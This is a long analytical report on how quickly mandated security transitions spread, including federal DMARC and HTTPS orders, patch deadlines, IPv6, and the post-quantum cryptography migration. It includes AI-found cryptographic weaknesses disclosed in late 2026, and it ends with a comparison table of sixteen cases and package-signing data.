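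The change was still fast. PR Newswire's *Half of federal agencies on track with DHS email requirement* (2018) reports Valimail's finding that the share rejecting forgeries was 4% a year earlier. A rise from 4% to 57% in a year implies a logistic growth rate (k) of about 3.5 per year, close to the 3.2 of the SHA-1 replacement. Agencies that missed the deadline could also formally comply by giving DHS a written plan, much as card companies could during the move from early TLS.

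### Almost nobody met every requirement

The 2017 directive also covered encryption of websites and email. By May 2019 agencies had completed each requirement on 83% to 99% of their systems, but only six of 83 agencies (7%) had met every requirement on every domain. Six had also done so in October 2018. Between those dates, three agencies reached full compliance and three others lost it.

Whether an agency fully complies depends partly on how many hosts it has. One agency in GAO's sample had 10 web hosts and another had 2,848. Suppose that each host has a 99.9% chance of complying and that failures are independent. The small agency then has a 99% chance of full compliance, but the large one has only a 6% chance (0.999 to the power 2,848). A measure that requires every host to comply will therefore show large organisations as failing almost all the time, even when nearly all their hosts comply.

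Agencies were furthest behind, at 83% completion, on the requirement to turn off old encryption methods in email, including Triple DES. More than 50 agencies used email suppliers that did not let them do so. DHS granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline.

### Websites that the scanner missed

In June 2015 OMB told agencies to serve all public websites only over HTTPS by the end of 2016. They also had to turn on HSTS, a setting that makes browsers use only encrypted connections. The 2017 directive repeated both requirements with a new deadline of 13 February 2018, more than 13 months after the first. GAO found that in May 2019, 90% of web hosts enforced HTTPS and 86% used HSTS properly.

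Starting in 2017, the .gov registry made compliance the default for new federal sites by automatically adding their domains to a list built into browsers. Browsers open domains on this list only over encrypted connections.

An audit by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog, shows how much compliance rates depend on which sites are counted. A public government dashboard put the department at 94%. The auditors tested sites and got 92%, so the dashboard was accurate for the sites it covered. But they found another 357 public sites that the dashboard had missed, because its scanner could not test sites reached by numerical address or through unusual ports. Only 48% of these met the requirements.

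The department had no inventory of its public websites. It had worked through the failures the dashboard published, which suggests that publishing them helped, but only for listed sites. Organisations would have the same difficulty meeting an order to control AI agents if they did not know which agents they were running.

The same audit found DMARC records on 134 of the department's 144 email domains. However, the email service that all its employees used did not meet the encryption requirements.

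### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

In May 2015, DHS gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems, counted from the day it notified them. Agencies previously had no fixed time limit. DHS used its own scans to find the flaws and confirm the repairs, so the compliance figures do not rely on agencies' own reports.

| Year starting 21 May | Fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
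|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

The average was two to three times the median each year because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time.

DHS blamed the fall in the last year on a 35-day government shutdown, which sent home many of the people who repaired flaws. The shutdown probably explains only part of the fall. It could directly delay repairs only for flaws that DHS found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, a total of 65 days. Even if agencies missed the limit for every flaw found in those 65 days, the share would have fallen from 85% to about 70%, not 61%, assuming DHS found flaws evenly through the year. A backlog after the shutdown or a cluster of new flaws could account for the rest.

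In April 2019 DHS cut the time agencies had to fix critical flaws to 15 days and set a 30-day limit for the next most serious class. In November 2021 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, added a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and usually gave agencies two weeks to fix recent ones. These deadlines are based on evidence of real attacks, not only on severity scores.

Repairs inside agencies' networks took much longer. In September 2016 DHS gave agencies 45 days to secure certain firewalls and other network devices against known hacking tools. The number still vulnerable fell 90% in three quarters, from 11,474 to 1,093, but took another six quarters to reach zero. Some devices were so old that agencies had to replace them, and others were essential to agencies' work.

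DHS could not scan these devices and relied on agencies' reports. It recorded the work as complete, but two of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample could not show that they had finished.

Weaknesses in agencies' most valuable systems were even harder to fix. A 2018 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix any serious weakness that a DHS assessment found. They missed that deadline for 160 of the 196 serious weaknesses found, sometimes because the fix required redesigning a network. DHS also fell behind, completing only 73 of the 142 assessments due in fiscal 2019.

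By contrast, agencies quickly carried out a 2017 order to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. By April 2018, seven months after the order, all had reported that they had removed it or never had it. Ten of the 12 agencies in the sample had none to remove.

### Multi-factor login, encryption and logging

In May 2021 President Biden gave agencies 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption. They had to encrypt both stored data and data in transit, as far as records laws and other laws allowed.

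The deadline fell in November 2021. GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) gives the results that 23 civilian agencies reported for fiscal 2022, which ended almost eleven months later:

| Measure | Share of systems | Agencies at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 85% | 5 |
| Encryption of stored data | 79% | 4 |
| Encryption of data in transit | 77% | 3 |

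Agencies reported these figures themselves, and GAO cited encryption as an example of a measure that may give an inaccurate picture. Inspectors general rated the security programmes of 15 of the 23 agencies ineffective that year.

The order looks more successful when measured by completed requirements. Security Intelligence, an IBM blog, reported that by April 2024 the three agencies leading the work had completed 49 of the order's requirements and partly completed five. These were tasks for the lead agencies, so they could all be complete while many systems across government still lacked multi-factor login.

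Agencies still differed widely four years after the order. OPM OIG (2025) found that the Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal staffing, had strong multi-factor login, with a phishing-resistant form on its public-facing systems. The Small Business Administration scored 2 out of 5 for managing identities and access in its fiscal 2025 audit, according to FedScoop. A score of 2 means an agency has written policies but does not apply them consistently.

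Agencies did much worse on another requirement that followed from the order. GAO found that 20 of 23 missed OMB's August 2023 deadline for reaching its highest level of event logging, the recording of activity on their systems. Most did not meet even the basic standard, according to Government Executive's *20 federal agencies miss the deadline for implementing cyber incident tracking requirements* (2023). On a related task, 16 of the 23 reported that at least 80% of their computers had software that watches for signs of attack.

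### Twenty years of IPv6 orders

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address. The older standard, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the central supply ran out in 2011. The newer standard, IPv6, allows vastly more, but the two cannot communicate directly, so most networks run both during the transition. Supporters of IPv6 argue that running both gives attackers more to exploit, though IPv6 is not mainly a security measure.

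OMB has ordered agencies to move to IPv6 three times. In 2005 it told them to enable IPv6 on their main networks by June 2008. In 2010 it set deadlines of September 2012 for public servers and September 2014 for the internal programs that connect to them. In 2020 it required agencies to turn IPv4 off on at least 20% of their networked devices by the end of fiscal 2023, 50% by the end of fiscal 2024 and 80% by the end of fiscal 2025.

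Four days before the 2012 deadline, IPv6 worked on 11% of 1,498 government domains, and 54% of the domains had made no progress, according to CircleID's *Most U.S. Agencies Expected to Miss IPv6 Deadline*. Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012) reported that a last-minute rush raised the working share to 16%. In 2020, OMB's *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* still told agencies that had not finished the 2012 and 2014 steps to do so "as soon as possible".

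By October 2025 no agency had publicly announced that it had met the 80% target. That is weak evidence of their progress, but *If Not Now, When?*, an HSToday commentary by a former technology co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, concludes that they fell well short. Its author has campaigned for IPv6 for over a decade, and admits that the task force may have underestimated agencies' resistance. The commentary attributes the shortfall to old systems, tight budgets, too few trained staff, products that handled IPv6 poorly, reluctance to change, and the lack of any consequence for missing the deadline.

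The DMARC and IPv6 orders required different work. An agency can change a DMARC policy by editing one line of text, once it has identified everyone who sends mail on its behalf. Turning off IPv4 requires every device and program to work without it, and IPv4 causes no trouble in the meantime. The lack of penalties cannot fully explain the slower move to IPv6, because the DMARC directive set none either. A lack of publicity wasn't the reason, since NIST published IPv6 results for each domain in 2012.

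### What companies did without an order

Few large companies followed the government's example on DMARC. In July 2018, 52% of federal domains rejected forged mail, compared with 5% of Fortune 500 companies, according to eWEEK. Only about a third of those companies had any DMARC policy. These figures came from Agari, which wanted companies as customers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the directive made a real difference.

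Federal orders influenced companies more through suppliers. An official at Akamai, which delivers web content for other organisations, told Route Fifty that the 2010 order had pressed suppliers to disclose their plans for IPv6. Public-sector customers were the first to use Akamai's service supporting both IPv4 and IPv6. Companies also had their own reasons for adopting IPv6, such as lower costs. By 2025 about half of American internet use had moved to IPv6, compared with more than 75% in France, Germany and India.

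In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from anyone who sends bulk mail to their users, which Google defines as about 5,000 messages a day. The rule applies to companies that no federal directive covers, and a sender that ignores it risks being unable to email customers who use those services. But a policy of "none" is enough to comply, so the rule does not require the difficult step that the 2017 directive required of agencies.

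## How far has the move to post-quantum cryptography come?

By February 2026, more than 60% of browser connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange, up from under 3% at the start of 2024. Browser makers and large hosting companies achieved this by changing defaults, without a deadline. The rest of the migration is far behind. Websites have barely begun to adopt post-quantum signatures, and auditors who examined 24 US agencies in 2025 found that none had finished preparing. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless brought the deadline for its most sensitive systems forward from 2035 to 2030 and 2031. That December it asked for a faster migration, after AI models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

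### What a large quantum computer would break

Today's key exchange and digital signatures rely on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method for undoing them with a quantum computer. It would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most of the internet uses for both key exchange and signatures. AES, in which both sides already hold the same key, would remain secure against it.

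Existing quantum computers are far too small to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number anyone had factored on one without shortcuts was 15. Researchers used to think that breaking such a key would take about 20 million qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, but in June 2025 Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, showed that fewer than one million would be enough. If the best machines doubled in size every 18 months, which Cloudflare calls a wild guess, Gidney's result alone would move the date when such a key could be broken from 2052 to 2045.

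Replacing key exchange is more urgent than replacing signatures, because eavesdroppers can record traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Nobody can use a quantum computer to forge a signature until a large enough one exists, so a website that replaced its signatures the day before that would still be safe.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the urgency in a short formula. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break today's methods. Some data will be exposed if:

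x + y > z

Suppose a hospital group starts migrating in January 2027, needs five years to finish and must keep patient records confidential for ten. Then x + y is 15. If the machine arrives in January 2045, z is 18 and the group has three years to spare.

If it arrives in January 2039, z is only 12 and they are three years too slow. A record they send in December 2031, just before finishing, has to stay secret until December 2041, but an eavesdropper who stored it could read it almost three years earlier. Anything they send from January 2029 until they finish could also be read before its ten years are up. To avoid this, they would have to finish in z − x = 2 years.

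The 2039 date comes from the same doubling rule and assumes that 100,000 qubits would be enough. Samuel Jaques of the University of Waterloo, who tracks progress in quantum computing, thinks the requirement cannot fall below 100,000 and expects it to exceed 242,000, which would mean 2041 or later.

For signatures, x is usually zero, because a forged signature is useful only when someone checks it. The hospitals would then have 12 years for work that takes five. For data that must stay secret for 20 years, x alone exceeds 18, so a machine in 2045 would expose some of what an organisation has already sent, however fast it migrates now.

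The formula's weak point is that nobody knows z. In a 2024 survey that Cloudflare cites, conducted before Gidney's result, well over half of the experts saw at least a roughly even chance of a quantum computer breaking 2,048-bit RSA within 15 years.

### A deadline brought forward

NIST opened a public competition for post-quantum methods in 2016 and chose from 82 submissions. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The table lists the main dates for adopting them. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for classified and military systems.

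| Authority | What the date covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | New purchases for national security systems | from 1 January 2027 |
| NSA | Existing national security systems | between 2030 and 2033 |
| White House | Other federal systems of high value or high impact | end of 2030 for key exchange, end of 2031 for signatures |
| White House | Federal contractors (rule still to come) | end of 2030 |
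| OMB | Agencies' remaining systems | 2035 |
| NIST (draft) | RSA and elliptic-curve methods | weaker versions deprecated after 2030, all disallowed after 2035 |
| Australia | National migration | 2030 |
| European Union | Member states' migration | 2030 or 2035, depending on the use |
| United Kingdom | National migration | 2035 |

The 2030 and 2031 dates come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order that President Trump signed on 22 June. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists it as Executive Order 14412, but the White House website listed the same text as 14409. News reports such as The Hacker News (2026) repeated the website's number.

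A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for the whole government. The order moved that date four to five years earlier, as The Hacker News reported, but only for priority systems. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), issued two days after the order, divides the work into five phases. Agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 listing the cryptography they use, then run pilots, and then move priority systems to the new key exchange by 2030 and the new signatures in 2031. They have until 2035 for everything else, and may take into account the risk and whether suppliers sell suitable products.

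Even so, bringing a deadline forward is unusual. The closest precedent is from the Year 2000 transition, when OMB moved the deadline from November 1999 to March 1999.

The 2030 date has not yet faced the pressure that usually causes a postponement. The card industry's council postponed its TLS deadline about six months before it fell due, Visa postponed its fuel-pump deadline ten months before, and European regulators relented three months before theirs. An authority can easily bring forward a deadline that is nine years away, because nobody is late yet. The order also covers the kind of high-value system in which agencies missed DHS's 30-day limit for most serious weaknesses.

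The government has more power over its suppliers. The order gave the council that writes federal purchasing rules until 19 December 2026 to propose that contractors use NIST's approved cryptography, including the post-quantum standards, by the end of 2030. The NSA's rule for new purchases takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Under that rule, a supplier that does not offer the new methods risks losing the sale.

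### Progress at each layer

| What is counted | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Browser connections to Cloudflare with post-quantum key exchange | under 3% (start of 2024) | over 60% (February 2026) |
| Responding sites among the million most popular that used it | – | 44% (June 2026) |
| Cloudflare customers' own servers that support it | under 1% (start of 2025) | about 10% (February 2026) |
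| Public certificates with post-quantum signatures | none in use (October 2025) | none visible (June 2026) |

The first and third rows come from Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026). The growth in browser connections implies a logistic growth rate (k) of at least 1.8 per year. That matches the rate of the chip-card switch in the first year after the liability shift, even though there was no penalty for failing to adopt post-quantum cryptography.

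When someone visits a site that uses Cloudflare, the browser connects to Cloudflare, which may then fetch the page over a separate connection to the customer's own server, called the origin. Sixty percent of browser connections have post-quantum protection, but only a tenth of origins are ready for it, so many pages travel part of the way without it. An eavesdropper could record the traffic on that part.

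The 10% is the share of scanned origins that can use post-quantum key exchange, though some of them may still prefer the old method. Cloudflare scans origins that support TLS 1.3, which the new method requires. The origin share is growing at least as fast as the share of browser connections did, with a k of about 2, but it started later. It was 0.5% in 2023 and hardly moved in 2024.

The 44% is from Helme's June 2026 crawl, in which 358,115 of 819,002 responding sites chose post-quantum key exchange. The crawl recorded a key exchange method for only about 647,000 of the responding sites, and 55% of those chose post-quantum. Helme had to upgrade the crawler first, because its older software could not offer the new method and so would have recorded no post-quantum sites.

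All of these connections use a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519, an existing elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic.

### Why key exchange moved first

Few organisations had to act to change the key exchange between browsers and large sites. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key exchange for nearly all its customers in October 2022, and Google did so for most of its own servers in 2023. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in March 2024 and on Android that November, when desktop Firefox also switched. Apple followed in the autumn of 2025. Each could act alone, because a browser and a server use the old method unless both support the new one.

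Even these companies were slow to reach that point. Google first tested post-quantum key exchange in Chrome in 2016. In a larger test with Cloudflare in 2018, a small share of connections failed. The smallest version of ML-KEM sends 1,568 bytes, compared with 64 for X25519, and post-quantum methods of that size can make a browser's opening message too long for one network packet. Some network equipment worked only if the message fit in one packet. Chrome's developers had to find the manufacturers and persuade them to fix it. Cloudflare thinks Chrome might have switched five years earlier without this problem.

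Origin servers belong to many different owners. Most can switch by updating their software, since OpenSSL and other widely used encryption libraries turned the method on by default in 2025. Cloudflare thinks this probably sped up growth that year. But each owner has to install the update, and some run old systems that are hard to change.

Signatures need more parties to act, and in a particular order. Cloudflare described the steps in October 2025:

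- Makers of the secure devices in which certificate authorities keep their signing keys have to support the new methods, and auditors have to check the devices.
- The CA/Browser Forum has to approve the methods for public certificates.
- Browser makers have to accept the new certificates.
- Site owners have to install a new certificate and keep an old one for visitors whose browsers do not support it.

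Cloudflare expected the first public post-quantum certificates in 2026 but did not expect all browsers to trust them before 2027. In June 2026, Helme listed only RSA and elliptic-curve keys among the sites' 646,540 certificates.

Size is a greater problem for signatures than for key exchange. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and a browser checks several signatures each time it connects to a site. Chrome's developers wanted to reduce this burden before accepting post-quantum certificates.

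Committees have also taken a long time to settle details. The Internet Engineering Task Force spent almost a year on two choices about ML-DSA, including how to store private keys. Nearly everyone preferred a 32-byte format, but some suppliers had already created keys that they could not convert to it, so the group allowed three formats. Its October 2025 draft for certificates that combine old and new signatures still contained 18 variants.

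### Federal agencies' preparations

GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) examined whether 24 large agencies had followed three preparatory practices based on OMB's guidance. None had fully done so. Agencies lacked experts in cryptography, procedures for listing their vulnerable systems and estimating the cost of replacing them, and plans for testing the new methods. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, and 12 of the agencies agreed.

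The report came out on 6 October 2026, but it is the public version of a sensitive report from September 2025. GAO spent the year between them working with the White House's cyber office on what it could publish. The findings predate the June 2026 order by at least nine months, so they cannot show how agencies responded to it. The plans that agencies owed OMB by 22 October 2026 would be better evidence of their response.

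The audit also used a strict test. An agency with a nearly complete inventory failed, just as agencies with one faulty web host failed the 2017 directive. The audit measured preparation, whereas the web figures measure use. Staff whose browsers had updated automatically were probably already using post-quantum key exchange on many websites, even if their agency had no plan.

### How long does one organisation need?

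Published estimates of y, the migration time in Mosca's inequality, range from months to more than ten years and are based on very different kinds of evidence.

SAFECode generalised its estimate of "ten or more years" from earlier changes of algorithm. OMB's phases add up to about nine years for a whole agency, but OMB fitted them to the order's dates and the existing 2035 target. They therefore show what the government wants and don't measure how long the work takes.

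Cloudflare's account of its own network is more useful because the company had done much of the work. In 2023 it asked every engineering team to stop what it was doing, list the connections its products relied on and upgrade them to post-quantum key exchange. Most upgrades were simple, and many teams found that a routine software update had already made the change, though checking could take a while. By October 2025 Cloudflare had upgraded most of its internal connections, but not all. It had upgraded one important connection, between its customers' devices and its network, only that September. Even with its unusual expertise, the company needed more than two years for key exchange alone.

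The shortest timetable, which is only a plan so far, comes from Anthropic (2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they now planned to finish migrating by mid-2027, less than seven months after the announcement, and to move their most critical systems first. They had previously planned to finish several years later. Both companies are young and probably have less old equipment than a bank or a government department.

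Nobody has yet followed a sample of organisations through the whole migration, since the standards are little more than two years old.

### What AI models found in late 2026

Two easily confused sets of discoveries became public within a few days of each other, one about post-quantum cryptography and the other about the older methods it is meant to replace.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its AI models had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on how hard it is to find certain points in a lattice. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure to keep keys short. The model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

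A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the algorithm does not currently threaten the standards. The algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. NIST designed that version to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes up to 2^128 guesses, so the older attacks still take far less computation. Ryan likewise wrote in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

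The result matters because, as the structured parts of the lattice get larger, the computation needed for the new attack grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected for any attack. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead gain strength by adding more parts of a fixed size, so the speed-up does not apply to them directly. CIRG still expects the attack to improve soon, though it does not know whether the improvements will make these standards easier to break. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its results strengthened the case for them.

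The other discoveries affect cryptography that people use today. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told the government about them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. *Feds* noted that NSA's guidance also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet switch.

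Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods or publish how they found the weaknesses. They added that the post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses and that the lattice papers were unrelated.

These discoveries change how to interpret z in Mosca's inequality. Planners have usually taken z as the time until someone builds a large quantum computer, but an attack that runs on ordinary computers could make it much shorter, and surveys of quantum experts would not predict such an attack.

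British and Australian agencies also called for a faster transition (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare, joined them (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and asked organisations to speed up their transition, starting with their riskiest systems.

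In 2011 the CA/Browser Forum also asked certificate authorities to abandon SHA-1 as soon as possible, but they did not. The new appeal may work better because some of the companies behind it control browsers and hosting services and can change defaults themselves.

### Migrating to a moving target

The other discoveries made the switch more urgent, but the lattice results gave organisations a reason to hesitate, because a company that switches to ML-KEM now might have to switch again. CIRG still advises against waiting, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break today's methods than the new attack needs to break ML-KEM.

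Researchers had cast doubt on post-quantum methods before. In 2018 Cloudflare and Google tested SIKE, a post-quantum method with very small keys, and in 2022 researchers broke it completely. In April 2024 Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm against some lattice problems. Ten days later, cryptographers found the error that invalidated it.

Hybrids limit the harm from such surprises. If someone broke ML-KEM, connections that also use X25519 would be as safe as they were before the migration. Official advice on hybrids differs, though. CIRG encourages combining methods with different mathematical foundations, while OMB told agencies that a hybrid is an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" that they should evaluate carefully before using. The choice is harder because the labs have not said whether the weaknesses in current methods affect the older half of the usual hybrid.

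SLH-DSA is already a standard for signatures that does not depend on lattices, although its signatures are much larger. Key exchange has no such standard yet: NIST chose HQC as a backup in March 2025 but has not finished the standard, and in June 2026 OMB mentioned HQC only as a possible future option.

HQC would also be an awkward replacement. Its weakest version sends about 7 kilobytes per connection, more than twice as much as the strongest version of ML-KEM. It relies on error-correcting codes, which Cloudflare considers similar enough to lattices that a major advance against one might also weaken the other. During the ten days of doubt about Chen's algorithm, Cloudflare considered HQC but found that a modified ML-KEM would still perform much better. CIRG has urged NIST to prioritize standards based on more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

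A second change would be much easier for some systems than for others. OMB wants agencies to make their systems "cryptographically agile", or able to change methods with little disruption, for example by editing a settings file. Many websites could replace ML-KEM without their owners doing anything, because Cloudflare or another host would change the default again. A satellite or a pacemaker is much harder to update, and some equipment may need new hardware each time the recommended method changes.

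## Why do some transitions take two years and others fifteen?

The quickest large transitions reached 90% within two or three years of the order, and the slowest have not reached it after ten. No single cause explains the difference. In the three quickest (the Year 2000 repair, the federal email order and the browsers' ban on SHA-1), each organisation could make most of the change on its own, in software. In two of the three, an organisation that was late also faced an immediate breakdown.

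### Sixteen cases side by side

Unless a cell gives a different starting point or date, the years to 90% run from the announcement and the share is as of the first deadline. A dash means the evidence supports no figure. "None" under slippage means the authority set no later date, even if it did little about latecomers.

| Change | Required by | First deadline | Slippage | Share at deadline | Years to 90% | Enforcement |
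|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 signatures | NIST, 2006 | end of 2010 | 3 years | – | – | instruction to agencies |
| SHA-1 certificates | Microsoft, then other browser makers, 2013 | January 2017 | under a month in Chrome | 99% of certificates | 2 to 3 | browsers reject the site |
| Triple DES | NIST, 2019 | end of 2023 | none | – | – | rule for agencies |
| TLS 1.0 in card payments | PCI council, 2015 | June 2016 | 2 years | under 12% of popular sites | over 10 | outside scans, with exceptions |
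| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in browsers | four browser makers, 2018 | first half of 2020 | about 4 months | 97% of popular sites had a newer version | 0 (94% at the announcement) | warnings, then refusal |
| Chip cards in shops | Visa and other networks, 2011 | October 2015 | none | 8.5% of storefronts | over 7 | liability for fraud |
| Chip cards at fuel pumps | Visa and other networks, 2011 | October 2017 | 3.5 years | 48% of fuel retailers (April 2021) | over 10 | liability for fraud |
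| Identity checks on online payments | EU law | September 2019 | 15 months | 99% of merchants, 82% of customers (2021) | – | sanctions, refused payments |
| Year 2000 repair | OMB | November 1999 | 8 months earlier | 92% of listed critical systems (March 1999) | 1.9 from the first count | budgets, and failure in January 2000 |
| HTTPS on federal sites | OMB, 2015 | end of 2016 | 13 months | – | at most 4 | public dashboard |
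| Rejecting forged email | DHS, 2017 | October 2018 | none | 57% to 74% of domains | at most 1.6 | DHS scans, monthly reports |
| IPv6 on public servers | OMB, 2010 | September 2012 | open-ended | 16% of domains | – | published results |
| TLS 1.3 in agencies | NIST, 2019 | January 2024 | up to 6 years | – | – | guidelines |
| Multi-factor login | White House, 2021 | November 2021 | none | 85% of systems (fiscal 2022) | – | agencies' own reports |
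| Highest level of event logging | OMB, 2021 | August 2023 | none | 3 of 23 agencies | – | agencies' own reports |
| Post-quantum cryptography in priority systems | White House, 2022 | 2035 | 4 to 5 years earlier | not yet due | not yet due | orders, purchasing rules |

The SHA-1 figure comes from PKI Consortium (2017), an industry body, which reported a Netcraft count showing that only 1.0% of more than 13 million certificates still used SHA-1 in January 2017. PKI Consortium (2016) reported that 84.1% of the 200,000 most popular sites supported SHA-1's replacement in December 2015, so adoption probably reached 90% in 2016. The 12% figure for card payments is an upper limit from a March 2018 scan that included many sites that took no cards.

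Only eight of the sixteen rows support an estimate of speed, and three of those estimates are lower bounds. Of the fifteen deadlines that have passed, authorities postponed seven by a year or more. Even when authorities kept a deadline, the organizations it covered were not always ready, as the rows for shops and event logging show.

### Refusals, defaults and immovable dates

The move away from SHA-1 is the best evidence for the power of gatekeepers, because a standards body and a gatekeeper both asked for the same change. Eight years after NIST's instruction, fewer than 2% of web certificates had stopped using SHA-1. Just over three years after Microsoft announced that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates, 99% had. The Heartbleed bug helped, but half of all certificates had switched before researchers published a lower estimate of the cost of an attack in autumn 2015, so fear of that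 attack cannot explain the speed.

The move away from early TLS fits the gatekeeper explanation worst. Almost a quarter of popular sites still accepted TLS 1.0 five years after browsers dropped it, because browsers rejected only sites that didn't support a newer version.

Defaults best explain the spread of post-quantum key exchange on the web, which is missing from the table because nobody set websites a deadline. Its share of browser connections to Cloudflare rose from under 3% to over 60% in about two years. Defaults explain TLS 1.3 less well, because browsers and large hosts also turned it on, but it took seven years to reach 75% of popular sites.

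Part of that gap comes from whether adoption is measured by connections or by sites. *Lessons learnt from previous migrations* (Chenu, 2024) asked cryptographers on a NIST mailing list how earlier changes had gone. In reply, John Mattsson cited a Cloudflare figure from February 2024 that put TLS 1.3 at more than 93% of connections. In May 2023, only 62% of popular sites supported it. A supplier's default changes the traffic that passes through that supplier, but not other traffic.

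The Year 2000 repair is the only case with a date that nobody could move, and agencies finished it on time. But they also had emergency funding and close supervision, so this case alone cannot show how much the date mattered. The liability date for shops is the worst fit for the idea that firm deadlines speed transitions, because Visa kept to it and few storefronts were ready. A shop that missed the date lost nothing until someone paid with a cloned card, whereas a program with two-digit years would fail on a known day.

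Deadlines also affect when people start. IT Business Edge's *Government Agencies Barely Pass DMARC Mandate* (2018) cites Agari's finding that DMARC adoption rose 38% in the 30 days before the interim deadline of January 2018. That deadline required only a published record, and agencies had three months to meet it.

### Parties, equipment, visibility and money

Fuel pumps are the clearest example of a transition delayed by the number of parties involved. A station could not switch until suppliers had certified its combination of pump, terminal and payment software. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers securely, is the opposite extreme. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Why are some protocols hard to deploy?* pointed out that anyone who controlled a server could start using SSH within minutes, without anyone else's cooperation.

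The European payment rule seems to contradict this explanation. Banks, payment firms, shops and customers all had to change, and 99% of merchants were ready within months of the enforced deadline. But many shops relied on an update from their payment supplier, so the rule affected far more organisations than had to do the work. The useful number for a forecast is how many separate organisations must act before the first one benefits.

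Equipment slowed the American chip migration most visibly. Mattsson wrote that cryptographic migrations often take much longer than 12 to 15 years, because hardware that lasts 20 years and cannot be updated is common. Many devices check new software against a key that nobody can change after manufacture. Others speed up one algorithm with dedicated circuits and would run its replacement too slowly. These limits probably help explain why Triple DES survives in bank terminals.

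The need for new equipment doesn't explain why NIST's SHA-1 instruction had so little effect, though. Most sites could have replaced a certificate without buying anything, but for eight years hardly any did. A transition that needs no new hardware can happen quickly, but owners still need a reason to act.

Making compliance visible to outsiders seems to have helped with forged email, where DHS scanned each agency's domains. It may also have helped at the Interior Department, where websites on the public dashboard complied far more often than those the scanner had missed. IPv6 fits this pattern worst, because 84% of domains missed the deadline even though NIST published each domain's results.

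The last of the seven causes is whether the organisation that pays for the change also benefits from it. Chip cards in American shops fit this explanation best, because adoption jumped in the month when the cost of counterfeit fraud moved from the banks to the shops. Federal email fits it worst, because agencies did the work while much of the benefit went to people who would otherwise have received forged messages.

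Paying adopters can also speed up a transition. A 2009 US law paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, but some kinds of hospital did not qualify. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that yearly adoption rose from 3.2% to 14.2% at eligible hospitals and from 0.1% to 3.3% at the others. The difference between the two increases suggests that the payments added about 7.8 percentage points a year. This is only an estimate because the two groups differed from the start, but few of the security cases have any comparison group.

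Mattsson suggested that doubt about the replacement can also slow a transition. Dual_EC_DRNG was a random-number generator based on elliptic curves, and many cryptographers came to believe that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. According to Mattsson, this made companies suspicious of elliptic-curve cryptography in general and significantly delayed the move to it. Some companies switched it off and went back to older, weaker methods. None of the table's columns would show this effect.

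### Mandated and voluntary adoption compared

The best direct comparison comes from software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries. A developer can sign a package so that users can check who made it. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured how often developers did so in 2023:

| Registry | Policy on signing | Files signed | Signatures valid |
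|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | played down from 2018, removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
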